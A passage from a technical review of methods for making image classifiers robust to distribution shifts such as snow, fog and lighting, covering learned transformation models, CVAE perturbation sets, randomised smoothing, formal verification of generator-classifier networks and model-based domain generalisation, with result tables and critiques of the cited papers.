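The comparison with AugMix is much weaker evidence. Random guessing among 50 classes would score 2%, and AugMix scored below that on three of the five corruptions. Its top-5 accuracies of 8.3%, 6.76% and 5.20% were also below the 10% expected from guessing. These figures more likely reflect a fault in AugMix's training or evaluation than its real performance, though Robey and colleagues treat them as real. AugMix's scores are plausible only on fog, where it beat MDA by 4.5 points, and frost, where it lost by 6.5. AugMix used no corrupted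 images, whereas MDA needed corrupted images of ten classes for each shift.

Another baseline, ADDA, has a similar problem. ADDA is an established technique for adapting a classifier to a new domain, and Robey and colleagues compared their methods with it using labelled images from the original condition and unlabelled images from the shifted one. ADDA did worse than no adaptation on six of seven shifts. On snowy traffic signs it scored 16.1%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary training and 74.5% for MDA, one of their methods. ADDA was designed for this task, so it probably needed better tuning. Robey and colleagues also report that their methods beat the baselines in every case, but on bright house numbers their method MAT scored 52.2% and ADDA scored 60.1%.

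### Two shifts at once and models from other datasets

Two transformation models can run one after the other,

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ),

so a developer with separate images of two shifts can generate images with both. Robey and colleagues tested classifiers on combinations that appeared in no training images.

| Combined shifts | Ordinary | MDA |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers: brightness and contrast | 54.9% | 67.2% |
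| ImageNet: brightness and contrast | 13.6% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet: brightness and snow | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet: brightness and fog | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet: contrast and fog | 8.4% | 23.2% |

The large gain on ImageNet for brightness and contrast is not typical. Most of the combined ImageNet shifts are also mild, since Robey and colleagues used corruption level 2 of 5 for brightness with contrast and level 1 for the rest. This probably explains why ordinary training scores 53.3% on brightness and snow together but only 20.9% on snow alone in the earlier experiment. The formula also gives both models the same δ, so training may miss some combinations, such as strong brightness with weak contrast. Drawing a separate δ for each model would avoid this.

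A model learned from one dataset can also improve accuracy on another. With MRT, a model that changes the background of handwritten digits from blue to red raised accuracy on Japanese characters with red backgrounds from 47.9% to 89.1%, although G's training data included no such characters. A model of brightness changes learned from German traffic signs raised accuracy on dark CURE-TSR signs from 47.6% to 73.0%.

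Transfer is less successful for snow. MDA raised accuracy on snowy CURE-TSR signs from 52.0% to 62.2% with a snow model learned from ImageNet pictures, and to 74.5% with one learned from CURE-TSR's own snowy images. The transferred model gave less than half the gain, perhaps because the artificial snow in the two datasets was made in different ways.

All these experiments require images of the expected shift, or of something close to it.

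| Experiment | Images for learning G | Labelled images for the classifier | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | No corruption and level 2 | No corruption | Levels 3 to 5 |
| New classes | Ten classes, clean and corrupted | 50 other classes, clean | The same 50 classes, corrupted |
| Combined shifts | Each shift separately | The original condition of either shift | Both shifts together |
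| Another dataset | First dataset, both conditions | Second dataset, original condition | Second dataset, shifted |
| Adaptation | Both conditions | Original condition | Shifted condition |

The method therefore prepares a classifier for a shift that the developer can name and has some images of. Most of the shifts in these tests are artificial. Only the experiments on house numbers and German traffic signs use natural variation, which Robey and colleagues obtained by sorting photographs by average brightness or by the difference between their lightest and darkest pixels.

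### Digits whose colour gives away the label

Two experiments in Robey's dissertation test the method on a spurious correlation. In one, every handwritten zero has a red background and every other digit has a blue one, both in the classifier's training set and in the two sets used to train G. The test digits all have red backgrounds. Ordinary training gives 9.8% accuracy, which is the share of zeros in the standard test set, so the classifier presumably labels every red image "zero". MRT gives over 97%. In the other, the digits 0 to 4 are blue and 5 to 9 are red, and MRT raises accuracy on red digits from 50.7% to over 96%.

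This success depends on G violating the push-forward condition. The training images contain no red sevens, so a model that matched their distribution exactly would never produce one. MUNIT produces them because it draws the style code independently of the content code, and its decoder can apply a red style to any digit. The discriminator could in principle reject red sevens, and G might stop making them with longer training or a stronger discriminator. Background colour is also an easy case, because it affects different pixels from the digit.

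### Better models and more robust classifiers

To find out how much the quality of G matters, Robey and colleagues trained one MUNIT model to increase the contrast of house-number photographs and saved copies of it after 10, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 training steps. They used each copy to train five classifiers by MRT, then tested the classifiers on real high-contrast photographs.

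Classifiers trained with later copies of G were more accurate. After 10 training steps, G produced only noise, and the classifiers were about as accurate as with ordinary training. The noise probably did little harm because MRT also trains on the original images. After 4,000 steps, G changed the contrast but kept the digits recognisable, and the classifiers were most accurate.

This is more direct evidence than measures of disentanglement can give, since it measures the accuracy of classifiers trained on the generated images. But longer training makes the pictures sharper, preserves the digits' identity more often, and brings the contrast closer to that of the test photographs. The experiment can't show which of these improvements matters most, and it covers only one shift. Robey and colleagues leave open how accurate a model has to be to help.

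### When a simple formula does as well

Some shifts don't need a learned model. For example, a program can brighten a photograph by multiplying its pixel values. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024), in *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift*, compared learned models with programmed changes on images of house numbers. They trained classifiers on dark images and tested them on images brightened with a standard software function. For the three learned-model methods, they used a brightness model that Robey and colleagues had already trained. They also tried hybrids. Two start MAT's gradient search from random draws instead of zero, and a third, AugMix-RT, keeps the AugMix variant with the highest loss. The table gives averages over five training runs.

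| Method | Accuracy, dark images | Accuracy, bright images | Calibration error, bright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 44.3% | 47.8 |
| Pixel adversarial | 89.4% | 50.7% | 36.2 |
| Random brightness changes | 87.3% | 77.7% | 19.0 |
| AugMix | 88.9% | 82.6% | 7.8 |
| MDA | 83.9% | 78.4% | 7.7 |
| MRT | 86.3% | 79.8% | 7.0 |
| MAT | 87.7% | 80.3% | 5.5 |
| MAT started from an MDA draw | 86.7% | 78.2% | 8.1 |
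| MAT started from an MRT draw | 87.8% | 76.9% | 8.9 |
| AugMix-RT | 88.9% | 82.7% | 5.8 |

Calibration error measures the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The learned model improves greatly on ordinary training, but AugMix is slightly more accurate without a learned model. Starting MAT from random draws lowers its accuracy, which suggests that a poor starting point is not its only weakness. Choosing the worst AugMix variant leaves accuracy almost unchanged but improves calibration.

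AugMix had an advantage in this test because its training variations came from the same software function that brightened the test images, while the learned model had to imitate brightness from photographs. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found no clear winner here or in further experiments, including some that changed the contrast and some that trained on a quarter of the data. They also found that MAT's results varied less between runs than the random methods' did, and suggest that searching for the worst variation may sometimes be better than sampling. In Robey and colleagues' experiments on bright house numbers, MAT did far worse than random sampling, so the ranking of the three methods seems to depend on details of the setup.

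There is therefore little reason to train a transformation model for a shift that a short program can reproduce. Learned models have more potential for shifts such as snow or fog, where no simple formula gives realistic images. There is still little evidence that they beat generic augmentation on such shifts, since the only usable comparisons with AugMix are for fog and frost, and those results are split.

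## Perturbation sets learned from paired images, and robustness guarantees

A transformation model trained on unpaired images can match both collections and still turn stop signs into yield signs. Pairs of images that show the same thing before and after a change remove this problem because they include the correct result for each original. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses such pairs to learn a perturbation set with an exact boundary. A developer can then measure how well the set covers real changes, and sometimes prove that a classifier's prediction stays the same everywhere inside it.

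### A latent ball of changes

Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a VAE whose networks also receive the original image x. The encoder takes x and its changed version x̃, and outputs a distribution over codes that could describe the change. The prior network takes only x, and outputs the mean m(x) and spread s(x) of a distribution over codes for changes that x might undergo. The decoder g reconstructs x̃ from x and a code. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior network's.

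After training, the perturbation set is

S(x) = { g(m(x) + u·s(x), x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε }.

The code u ranges over a ball of radius ε, and the decoder turns each point of the ball into an image. To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode the pairs in a validation set and take the largest distance between any code and the prior mean. They would rather have a set that is too large than one that leaves out real changes.

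They define two conditions for a good set. The necessary subset condition requires S(x) to contain an image x′ close to the real changed image x̃, d(x′, x̃) < τ, where d is a distance such as mean squared error and τ is a tolerance. The sufficient likelihood condition requires the model's probability density for x̃, averaged over random codes u in the ball, to be at least a threshold ℓ, E[p(x̃ | u, x)] ≥ ℓ. Worst-case search needs the first condition because it can only find images in the set. Random sampling also needs the second, because a set could contain heavy snow but produce it only once in a million draws.

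### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 connects the first condition to the training loss. Suppose that, for a given pair, the decoder's squared error averages at most D over codes from the encoder, and that the KL divergence is at most ½(K₁ + … + K_k), where K_i limits the contribution of the i-th of k latent numbers. Let r be the radius of the ball that holds a fraction 1 − α of a standard k-dimensional normal distribution. Then some code u satisfies both

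‖u‖ ≤ Br + √(K₁ + … + K_k) and ‖g(m(x) + u·s(x), x) − x̃‖² ≤ D/(1 − α),

where B is at least 1 and depends on the K_i. As D and the K_i approach zero, the radius approaches r and the error approaches zero.

The error bound follows from an argument about averages. If every code in the ball had an error above D/(1 − α), those codes alone would push the average above D. With α = ½, for example, at least one code in the ball has an error of at most 2D. The ball is centred on the encoder's mean, but the perturbation set is centred on the prior mean. The factor B accounts for the difference in spread between the two distributions, and the square root accounts for the distance between their means.

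The theorem assumes a low loss. It doesn't show that training will reach one, or that a loss measured on training pairs will hold for new images, so a developer has to measure the loss on held-out pairs. Wong and Kolter add that VAEs usually keep a gap between the two distributions, which may make the ideal limits unattainable.

The bound is loose for their own model of image corruptions. The model's average KL divergence is 69.3, which makes the square-root term about 11.8, and r is about 22 for a code of roughly 500 numbers. The theorem therefore requires a radius of at least 34, but the set they use has a radius of 28. The evidence that this set covers real corruptions comes from measurement rather than the theorem. A second theorem bounds the average error over random codes, but its bound grows exponentially with the K_i and r.

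Neither theorem limits how far the set can stray from real changes. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that has a single spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the maximum error grows without limit while the average error falls towards zero. A well-trained CVAE could therefore still produce an image with the wrong label at some rare code, and a worst-case search would look for that code.

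The table gives their errors on test pairs, measured as the mean squared difference from the real changed image. The datasets may scale pixel values differently, so the figures are best compared within a row.

| Changes | Closest image in the set | Random image | Farthest image found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated, resized and moved | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
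| Lighting of real scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

A large value in the last column isn't necessarily a fault, because a digit turned left differs greatly from the same digit turned right. Few pairs were enough for the digits, since the closest image was as accurate with one changed version of each digit as with an unlimited number.

### Training on the learned set

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter paired each of 50,000 training images with 12 versions, each artificially corrupted by an effect such as fog, snow or blur at the highest severity. They then trained classifiers on these corrupted images, on random draws from the perturbation set, or on the worst images found by gradient steps in the latent ball. Half of the corrupted images have latent codes within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters within 10.2.

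| Training | Clean images | The 12 corruptions | Three new corruptions | Under search, ε = 3.9 | Under search, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random draws | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst-case search | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Training on generated images worked better than training on the real corrupted images the generator had learned from, by 2.8 points on the familiar corruptions and 4.6 on the new ones. The new corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) belong to the same broad families as the familiar ones. Worst-case search during training made almost no difference to these figures, and helped mainly when the test also searched the same latent ball, as with AdvMix. Wong and Kolter overstate this advantage in their text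 when they compare 66% at radius 3.9 with 17.8% for training on real corrupted images. The 17.8% is the result at radius 10.2, and the correct figure for radius 3.9 is 37.2%.

AugMix scored 82.9% on the new corruptions without training on any corrupted images. Wong and Kolter note that AugMix's public code gives lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than its developers reported, so its true score may be higher.

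The second experiment trained classifiers to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper, in photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. Training on all the real lighting conditions gave 45.2% accuracy on held-out scenes. Training on generated images gave 41.5% with random draws and 41.7% with worst-case search, while training on a single fixed lighting gave 37.2%. Worst-case search did best only when the test also searched for the worst lighting. Its lead over training on the real photographs then grew from 1.4 points at radius 7.35 to 8.3 points over the full ball (35.4% against 27.1%). A learned set may therefore add little to ordinary accuracy if a developer already has labelled photographs of the shift.

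### Smoothing the latent code

Accuracy under search can be too optimistic, because a stronger search might find more errors. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the quality of a search. As *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes it, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and returns the class that the original classifier predicts most often. Wong and Kolter add the noise to the latent code instead of the pixels:

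ĥ(u) = the most frequent class of h(g(m(x) + (u + noise)·s(x), x)),

where h is the classifier and each number in the noise has standard deviation σ. If the winning class has probability at least p > ½ when u = 0, the smoothed prediction is the same for every code within the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The formula holds because, when the centre of the noise moves by a distance R, the winning class keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), which equals ½ when R = σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument requires no assumptions about the generator or classifier, so it works for networks of any size.

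For example, suppose σ = 1.22 and the classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy images "frog". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.89. Since Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, the certified radius is 1.22 × 1.23 ≈ 1.5. If the classifier labels all 10,000 images "frog", p is at least 0.9993 and the radius is 3.9, the largest possible with this noise level and sample size. Wong and Kolter chose three noise levels so that the largest possible radii would be 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2.

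| Noise σ | The 12 corruptions | Three new corruptions | Certified at radius 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 92.5% | 84.2% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 92.6% | 83.9% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 84.7% | 65.0% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The certified columns give the share of test images whose prediction is both correct and certified. Corruptions differ in how far their codes lie from the centre, so a radius corresponds roughly to a list of corruption types. A ball of radius 5 includes defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but not snow, fog or frost, so even the best result at radius 3.9 does not guarantee robustness to snow.

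More noise allows a larger radius but moves the codes out of the region where the generator works well. Wong and Kolter suggest that this caused the failure at 10.2, and they estimate the noise's length at about 23. But noise made up of roughly 500 numbers with a standard deviation of 3.19 should have a length of about 70, far outside the ball of radius 28, so the problem may be worse than they suggest.

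On the lighting task, smoothing gave 30.7% accuracy under changed lighting and 12.4% certified accuracy at radius 7.35, which covers half the real lighting changes. Adversarial training had 39.4% accuracy against attacks found by searching within that radius, but this accuracy is not certified.

The latent version is also harder to apply to real photographs than smoothing in pixel space. A developer can add pixel noise directly to a snowy photograph from a camera, but computing ĥ(u) requires the clear version of the photograph and the latent code that turns it into the snowy one, and the developer has neither. The certificate therefore covers a vote among generated images, not the ordinary classifier's prediction on the snowy photograph.

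Smoothing is also slow. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that each certificate usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples, and latent smoothing must also pass every sample through the generator. Latent smoothing is still in use, however. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies it to ordinary classifiers and to concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts and then the label from them. The paper adds a separate certificate against flipped concepts to compare robustness to image changes with robustness to concept errors.

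### Proving a property of the joined network

Formal verification keeps the ordinary classifier and joins it to the generator, which gives a single network from latent code to class scores:

F(u) = h(g(m(x) + u·s(x), x)).

A verifier then tries to prove that the correct class has the highest score for every u in a chosen region. It computes a set that contains every possible output of the first layer, then uses that set to do the same for the next layer, and so on up to the class scores. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, but it may fail to prove a true one if its sets are too large.

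The simplest sets are boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for each number. Suppose a generator makes two pixels, a = z and b = 1 − z, with z between 0 and 1, and the classifier is correct when a + b − 0.5 is positive. This expression always equals 0.5, so the classifier is always correct. A box only limits a and b to between 0 and 1 each, which allows the expression to take any value from −0.5 to 1.5, so the verifier can't prove that the classifier is correct. It can if it instead tracks the line of possible (a, b) pairs from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

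*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) uses lines in this way. Its verifier, ApproxLine, starts with the straight path between two latent codes. Layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, bend the path into more and more pieces. To save memory, ApproxLine puts boxes around groups of short neighbouring pieces and keeps the longer pieces exact. Standard verifiers that use convex sets proved nothing in the paper's experiments. Any convex set that contains a face turned left and the same face turned right also contains the meaningless average of the two pictures.

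They verified a decoder with 74,128 neurons joined to a detector of 40 facial attributes with 24,676 neurons. As one face turned from its original direction to its mirror image, at least 32 of the 40 predictions provably stayed the same along the whole path with each of four generative models. Adding a moustache to one face left 30 predictions provably unchanged. Where a prediction changed, ApproxLine could bound the share of the path on which it kept its value, which for "no beard" was between 83.522% and 83.528%. These results show that the proofs are possible for networks of this size, but tests on single faces provide little evidence of the detector's general robustness. A change in "no beard" may not be an error, since the added facial hair can change the right answer.

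Mirman, Hägele and colleagues renamed the verifier GenProve in the published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021). *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) reports that GenProve gave full proofs for 23.8% of the paths tested with a network of 64,000 activations.

Lines cover only one path at a time. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, verify whole regions around the centre of a CVAE's latent space, using Wong and Kolter's kind of model. The main difficulty is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that produces each pixel value, because most verifiers handle only functions made of straight pieces. Their procedure is:

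1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Ask an existing verifier for a proof or a counterexample.
3. If there is a counterexample, check whether its values fit the real sigmoids. If they do, the classifier has failed.
4. If they don't, add a bound made of two straight pieces that excludes the false counterexample, and try again.

For instance, the sigmoid rises from 0.50 to 0.88 between inputs 0 and 2, and a straight lower bound allows an output of 0.69 at input 1. A counterexample with an output of 0.70 at input 1 is false, because the real value is 0.73. Replacing the bound with two lines that meet at 0.73 rules out that counterexample. These refinements raised the average certified radius by about 5 to 13%, depending on the networks.

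The networks were very small. For handwritten digits, the generator had 8 latent numbers, 400 hidden units and 784 output pixels, and the classifier had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The CIFAR-10 classifier had two convolutional layers of three filters each and a layer of 25 units. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images Wu and colleagues could certify after ordinary training.

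| Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits: size | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits: shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits: rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10: brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10: fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The remaining images include real failures and cases where the verifier reached its 20-minute limit. Even the largest region covers little of the learned variation, since fewer than one in 2,000 random codes from the prior would fall inside it.

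Training on the expected change made robustness easier to prove. For sheared digits at radius 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 86.6% of images after training with MDA, 73.8% after pixel-based adversarial training and 62.4% after ordinary training. (Their version of MDA took ten steps of gradient ascent, so it resembled what Robey and colleagues call MAT.) Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky and colleagues) reached only 37.0%, although its accuracy on generated shears (78.7%) nearly matched that of pixel-based adversarial training (79.5%). Two classifiers with similar average accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many images they classify correctly throughout a region.

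Robey, a co-author of this work, contrasts its deterministic guarantees with the probabilistic ones of smoothing, which in Wong and Kolter's tests had a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate. But deterministic verification is hard to scale, and in 2025 *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* still described most formal verifiers as limited to models much smaller than those in practical use. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) applies work on joined networks to another setting. It uses integer programming to bound the noise that a hostile generator can add to a transmitted image. It then verifies, for example, that a receiver still recognises a red traffic light under every combination of that noise, blur and channel noise. The generator models an attacker, and the bounds don't cover changes such as snow.

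### Leaving out the decoder

The decoder accounts for most of the computation in a joined network because it has to produce every pixel. Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid this computation during verification by splitting the classifier into early layers, which extract features, and a final part, which chooses the class. They pass the features through an invertible layer and train a generative model that uses the layer's output as its latent code. To check a latent region, the verifier runs the invertible layer backwards to get the corresponding features, then passes them through the final part of the classifier. The decoder is used only for training and for turning counterexamples into images.

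The table compares the two routes on 100 queries for each model. Most queries test whether the prediction stays the same between two versions of an image, such as a face and its mirror image. Ranges in the table cover results from several versions of the method.

| Classifier | Route | Activations to verify | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, faces | Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 0 |
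| Small network, faces | Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 7 |
| Small network, faces | ResNet-18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 58 |
| Small network, faces | No decoder | 64 to 1,300 | 88 to 99 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | No decoder | 1,000 to 1,500 | 94 to 96 | 0 |
| MobileNetV2, traffic signs | No decoder | 640 | 93 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, 3D objects | No decoder | 1,000 to 1,500 | 92 to 94 | 0 |

Each route defines its region in a different latent space, so the higher rates don't show that the same property has become easier to prove. The version that proved 99 queries verified a single layer with 64 activations. All the layers before it helped define the region, so the proof doesn't cover a real head turn if the early layers map it to features outside that region. Hanspal and Lomuscio answer that the early layers and the invertible layer together act like the separate encoder in the older route.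 Their region also includes the features of the two original photographs, whereas a decoder supplies only reconstructions of them.

Such a region can correspond only loosely to images. On faces, only 34% of their counterexamples still fooled the full classifier after the decoder turned them into images, though a short search nearby then found a valid counterexample in every case. Proofs for a full region around one code were also much harder than proofs for a path. Fewer than 10% of the region proofs succeeded when each latent number could move by at most 0.01.

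### When a certificate applies to a real photograph

A proof through a decoder covers the images that the decoder makes from the chosen region. It applies directly to a real snowy photograph x̃ only if some code in that region reproduces x̃ exactly. If the nearest generated image x′ is a distance ρ away, the developer also needs a proof that no pixel change of size ρ alters the prediction at x′. The certified rates above don't include this second proof. Theorem 1 can bound ρ for a pair whose loss the developer has measured, but measuring the loss requires both the clean and the changed image, and a photograph taken in use comes without its clean version.

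*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) states a similar requirement for certificates along a latent path. A certificate is sound only if both the verifier and the path are sound, and the path has to contain the codes of all the intended changes. The paper also represents independent changes as perpendicular latent directions, so that a proof about one change doesn't include another.

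A poor generator can make certification easier. If a decoder ignores its latent code, the perturbation set contains a single image, and any classifier that labels this image correctly passes. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn that a classifier can look robust to a variation only because the decoder is unable to show it. If the decoder turns a stop sign into a yield sign, a classifier certified to keep predicting "stop" will mislabel the generated image.

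Wu and colleagues therefore propose that people inspect both the generated changes and the counterexamples. A counterexample that shows a recognisable sign in plausible snow suggests a fault in the classifier, while an unrecognisable sign suggests a fault in the generator. A successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect, so a developer has to check the generator separately on held-out pairs of real images.

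## Domain generalisation with learned transformations between domains

Training a classifier to handle a specific shift, or certifying that it does, requires images that show the shift. In domain generalisation, the developer has labelled images from several domains but none from the domain where the classifier will be used. A transformation learned between the known domains can still help if the unknown domain differs from them in much the same way as they differ from each other.

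### Benchmarks and the choice of settings

Most comparisons use DomainBed, a software package with seven datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Each experiment trains a model on all domains but one and measures its accuracy on the held-out domain. The reported score is the average over all choices of held-out domain. Two of the datasets are coloured and rotated versions of MNIST. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives the sizes of the other five.

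| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | Four photo collections | 5 | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clipart, product pictures, photographs | 65 | 15,558 |
| TerraIncognita | Camera traps at four locations | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 345 | 586,575 |

A developer has to choose the learning rate and other settings without labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose these settings, and they compare three rules for doing so. The table shows their results for ERM and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues tested on coloured digits.

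| Rule for choosing settings | ERM, PACS | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 85.7% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Best average accuracy when each training domain is left out in turn | 83.3% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Best accuracy on held-out images from the test domain | 87.1% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The choice of rule changes ERM's score on PACS by almost four points. On the coloured digits, IRM has a clear advantage only when the settings are chosen using the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this third rule an oracle and don't consider it valid for benchmarking, because the test domain isn't available in real use. The first rule is the usual one today. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, applies it to the five datasets above with a ResNet-50 pretrained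 on ImageNet.

### A classifier that ignores the change of domain

In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey and colleagues assume that a transformation G(x, e) turns an underlying image x into its version in domain e. The same cells, for instance, differ in colour and contrast between two hospitals that stain their slides differently. They also assume that the transformation leaves the label probabilities alone:

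P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Yᵉ = y | Xᵉ = G(x, e)) for every domain e.

This rules out both concept shift and transformations that hide the object. For example, if a blizzard made stop signs and yield signs look alike, the snowy image would not determine the label even though the clear image did.

Under these assumptions, the task is to minimise the loss under the worst setting of G. Robey and colleagues remove the search for the worst setting by considering only classifiers f whose prediction doesn't change with the domain:

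minimise E[loss(f(X), Y)] subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for almost every x and every e.

Such a classifier has the same loss in every domain, so there is no need to search for the worst one. The restriction does not raise the lowest achievable loss if f can represent the true label probabilities, because G does not change those either.

No developer can enforce exact equality on a neural network, or check it in domains that supplied no data. Robey and colleagues therefore relax the constraint to

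E[d(f(X), f(G(X, e)))] ≤ γ for every e,

where d measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities and γ is a small margin. They then move the constraint into the objective, which gives the dual problem. With a single multiplier λ for all domains, as in their experiments, it is

max over λ ≥ 0 of min over w of [average loss + λ × (average difference − γ)],

where w stands for the classifier's weights. The multiplier acts as a price for breaking the constraint, and training adjusts it automatically. The resulting algorithm, MBDG, takes its transformation model from MUNIT, the network that splits an image into a content code and a style code. After training MUNIT on images from the training domains, MBDG repeats these steps:

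1. Take a batch of labelled images from the training domains.
2. Keep each image's content code, draw a random style code and generate a second version of the image.
3. Compute the loss on the original images, and the average KL divergence between the predictions for the two versions.
4. Change w to lower the loss plus λ times the divergence. This is the primal step.
5. Add η × (divergence − γ) to λ, and set λ to zero if the result is negative. This is the dual step.

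With the default values η = 0.05 and γ = 0.025, a divergence of 0.425 raises λ by 0.02 per batch, so a hundred such batches raise the constraint's weight in the objective by 2. Once the divergence drops to 0.005, λ falls by 0.001 per batch.

MBDG generates one random version of each image rather than searching for the worst one. Unlike the data augmentation in MDA, it never trains on labelled generated images. Label leakage is still harmful, because if a faulty G turns a stop sign into a yield sign, the classifier has to give both the same prediction.

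### What the guarantee covers

Let P* be the lowest loss in the original constrained problem, and D the optimal value of the dual problem computed from N images and the training domains. Robey and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

|P* − D| ≤ Lγ + εk(1 + ‖λ*‖) + O(√(log N / N)).

The first term is the cost of the margin, and L limits how fast the optimal loss changes with γ. The second is the cost of using a neural network, which can approximate any classifier in the original problem to within ε. Here k is a constant and λ* is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter constraint. The third term is the cost of finite data. The result needs all of the following:

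- The domains differ only through G, G leaves the label probabilities unchanged, and the developer knows G.
- The N images are independent draws from the underlying distribution, before any domain has altered them.
- The loss and d are non-negative, convex and bounded, and change smoothly with the predictions. In addition, d is zero only for identical predictions.
- The optimal loss changes at most in proportion to γ.
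- Some classifier satisfies every constraint with room to spare.
- The class of networks has finite VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a labelling it can fit.

A second theorem shows that alternating primal and dual steps come close to P*. It also requires enough small dual steps and a near-optimal solution at every primal step. Finally, it requires that, for any two networks in the class, a third comes close to the weighted average of their predictions.

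Several of these conditions fail in practice. Nobody has images from the underlying distribution, so MBDG uses images from the training domains instead. MUNIT only approximates G, and Robey and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be expected to capture all the variation in unseen domains. The KL divergence has no upper limit unless the network's probabilities stay above some positive minimum.

The bound also guarantees less than it seems to, since it has no term for the number or variety of training domains. Suppose there is one training domain, in which every 0 is red and every 1 is green, and G leaves that domain's images unchanged. Every classifier then meets the constraint. A classifier that uses only colour can reach a loss of zero, as can one that uses only shape, so P* and D are equal. Yet the colour classifier is wrong on every green 0. The theorem compares the optimal values of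 two problems and doesn't limit a trained classifier's loss in a new domain. One step of its proof is justified only if a classifier that meets the constraint in the training domains also meets it in all the others.

MBDG avoids this example in practice because it draws random styles instead of using only the styles of the training domains. The range of styles that MUNIT can produce then protects the classifier, but the theorem does not cover that range.

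### Results on digits, cells, land use and drawings

Robey and colleagues tested MBDG on three DomainBed datasets (the coloured digits, PACS and VLCS) and on two from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 small images of tissue from five hospitals, labelled for tumour detection. FMoW contains aerial images labelled by land use. For the DomainBed datasets, they chose settings by leaving out each training domain in turn. For Camelyon17, they used a validation hospital that appears in neither the training nor the test data.

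| Dataset | ERM | Best other baseline | MBDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 36.7% | 40.7% | 68.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 73.3% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| FMoW | 51.3% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| PACS | 83.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The gain on FMoW is only one point, about twice the reported spread. On PACS the whole improvement comes from sketches, where accuracy rose from 74.8% to 85.2%. Accuracy on art fell from 83.2% to 80.6%. Robey and colleagues describe 85.6% as the best known result for PACS, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reported 85.7% for ERM under a different selection rule. On VLCS, which is not in the table, MBDG was competitive with the other methods and led by nearly two points on LabelMe, one of the four photo collections.

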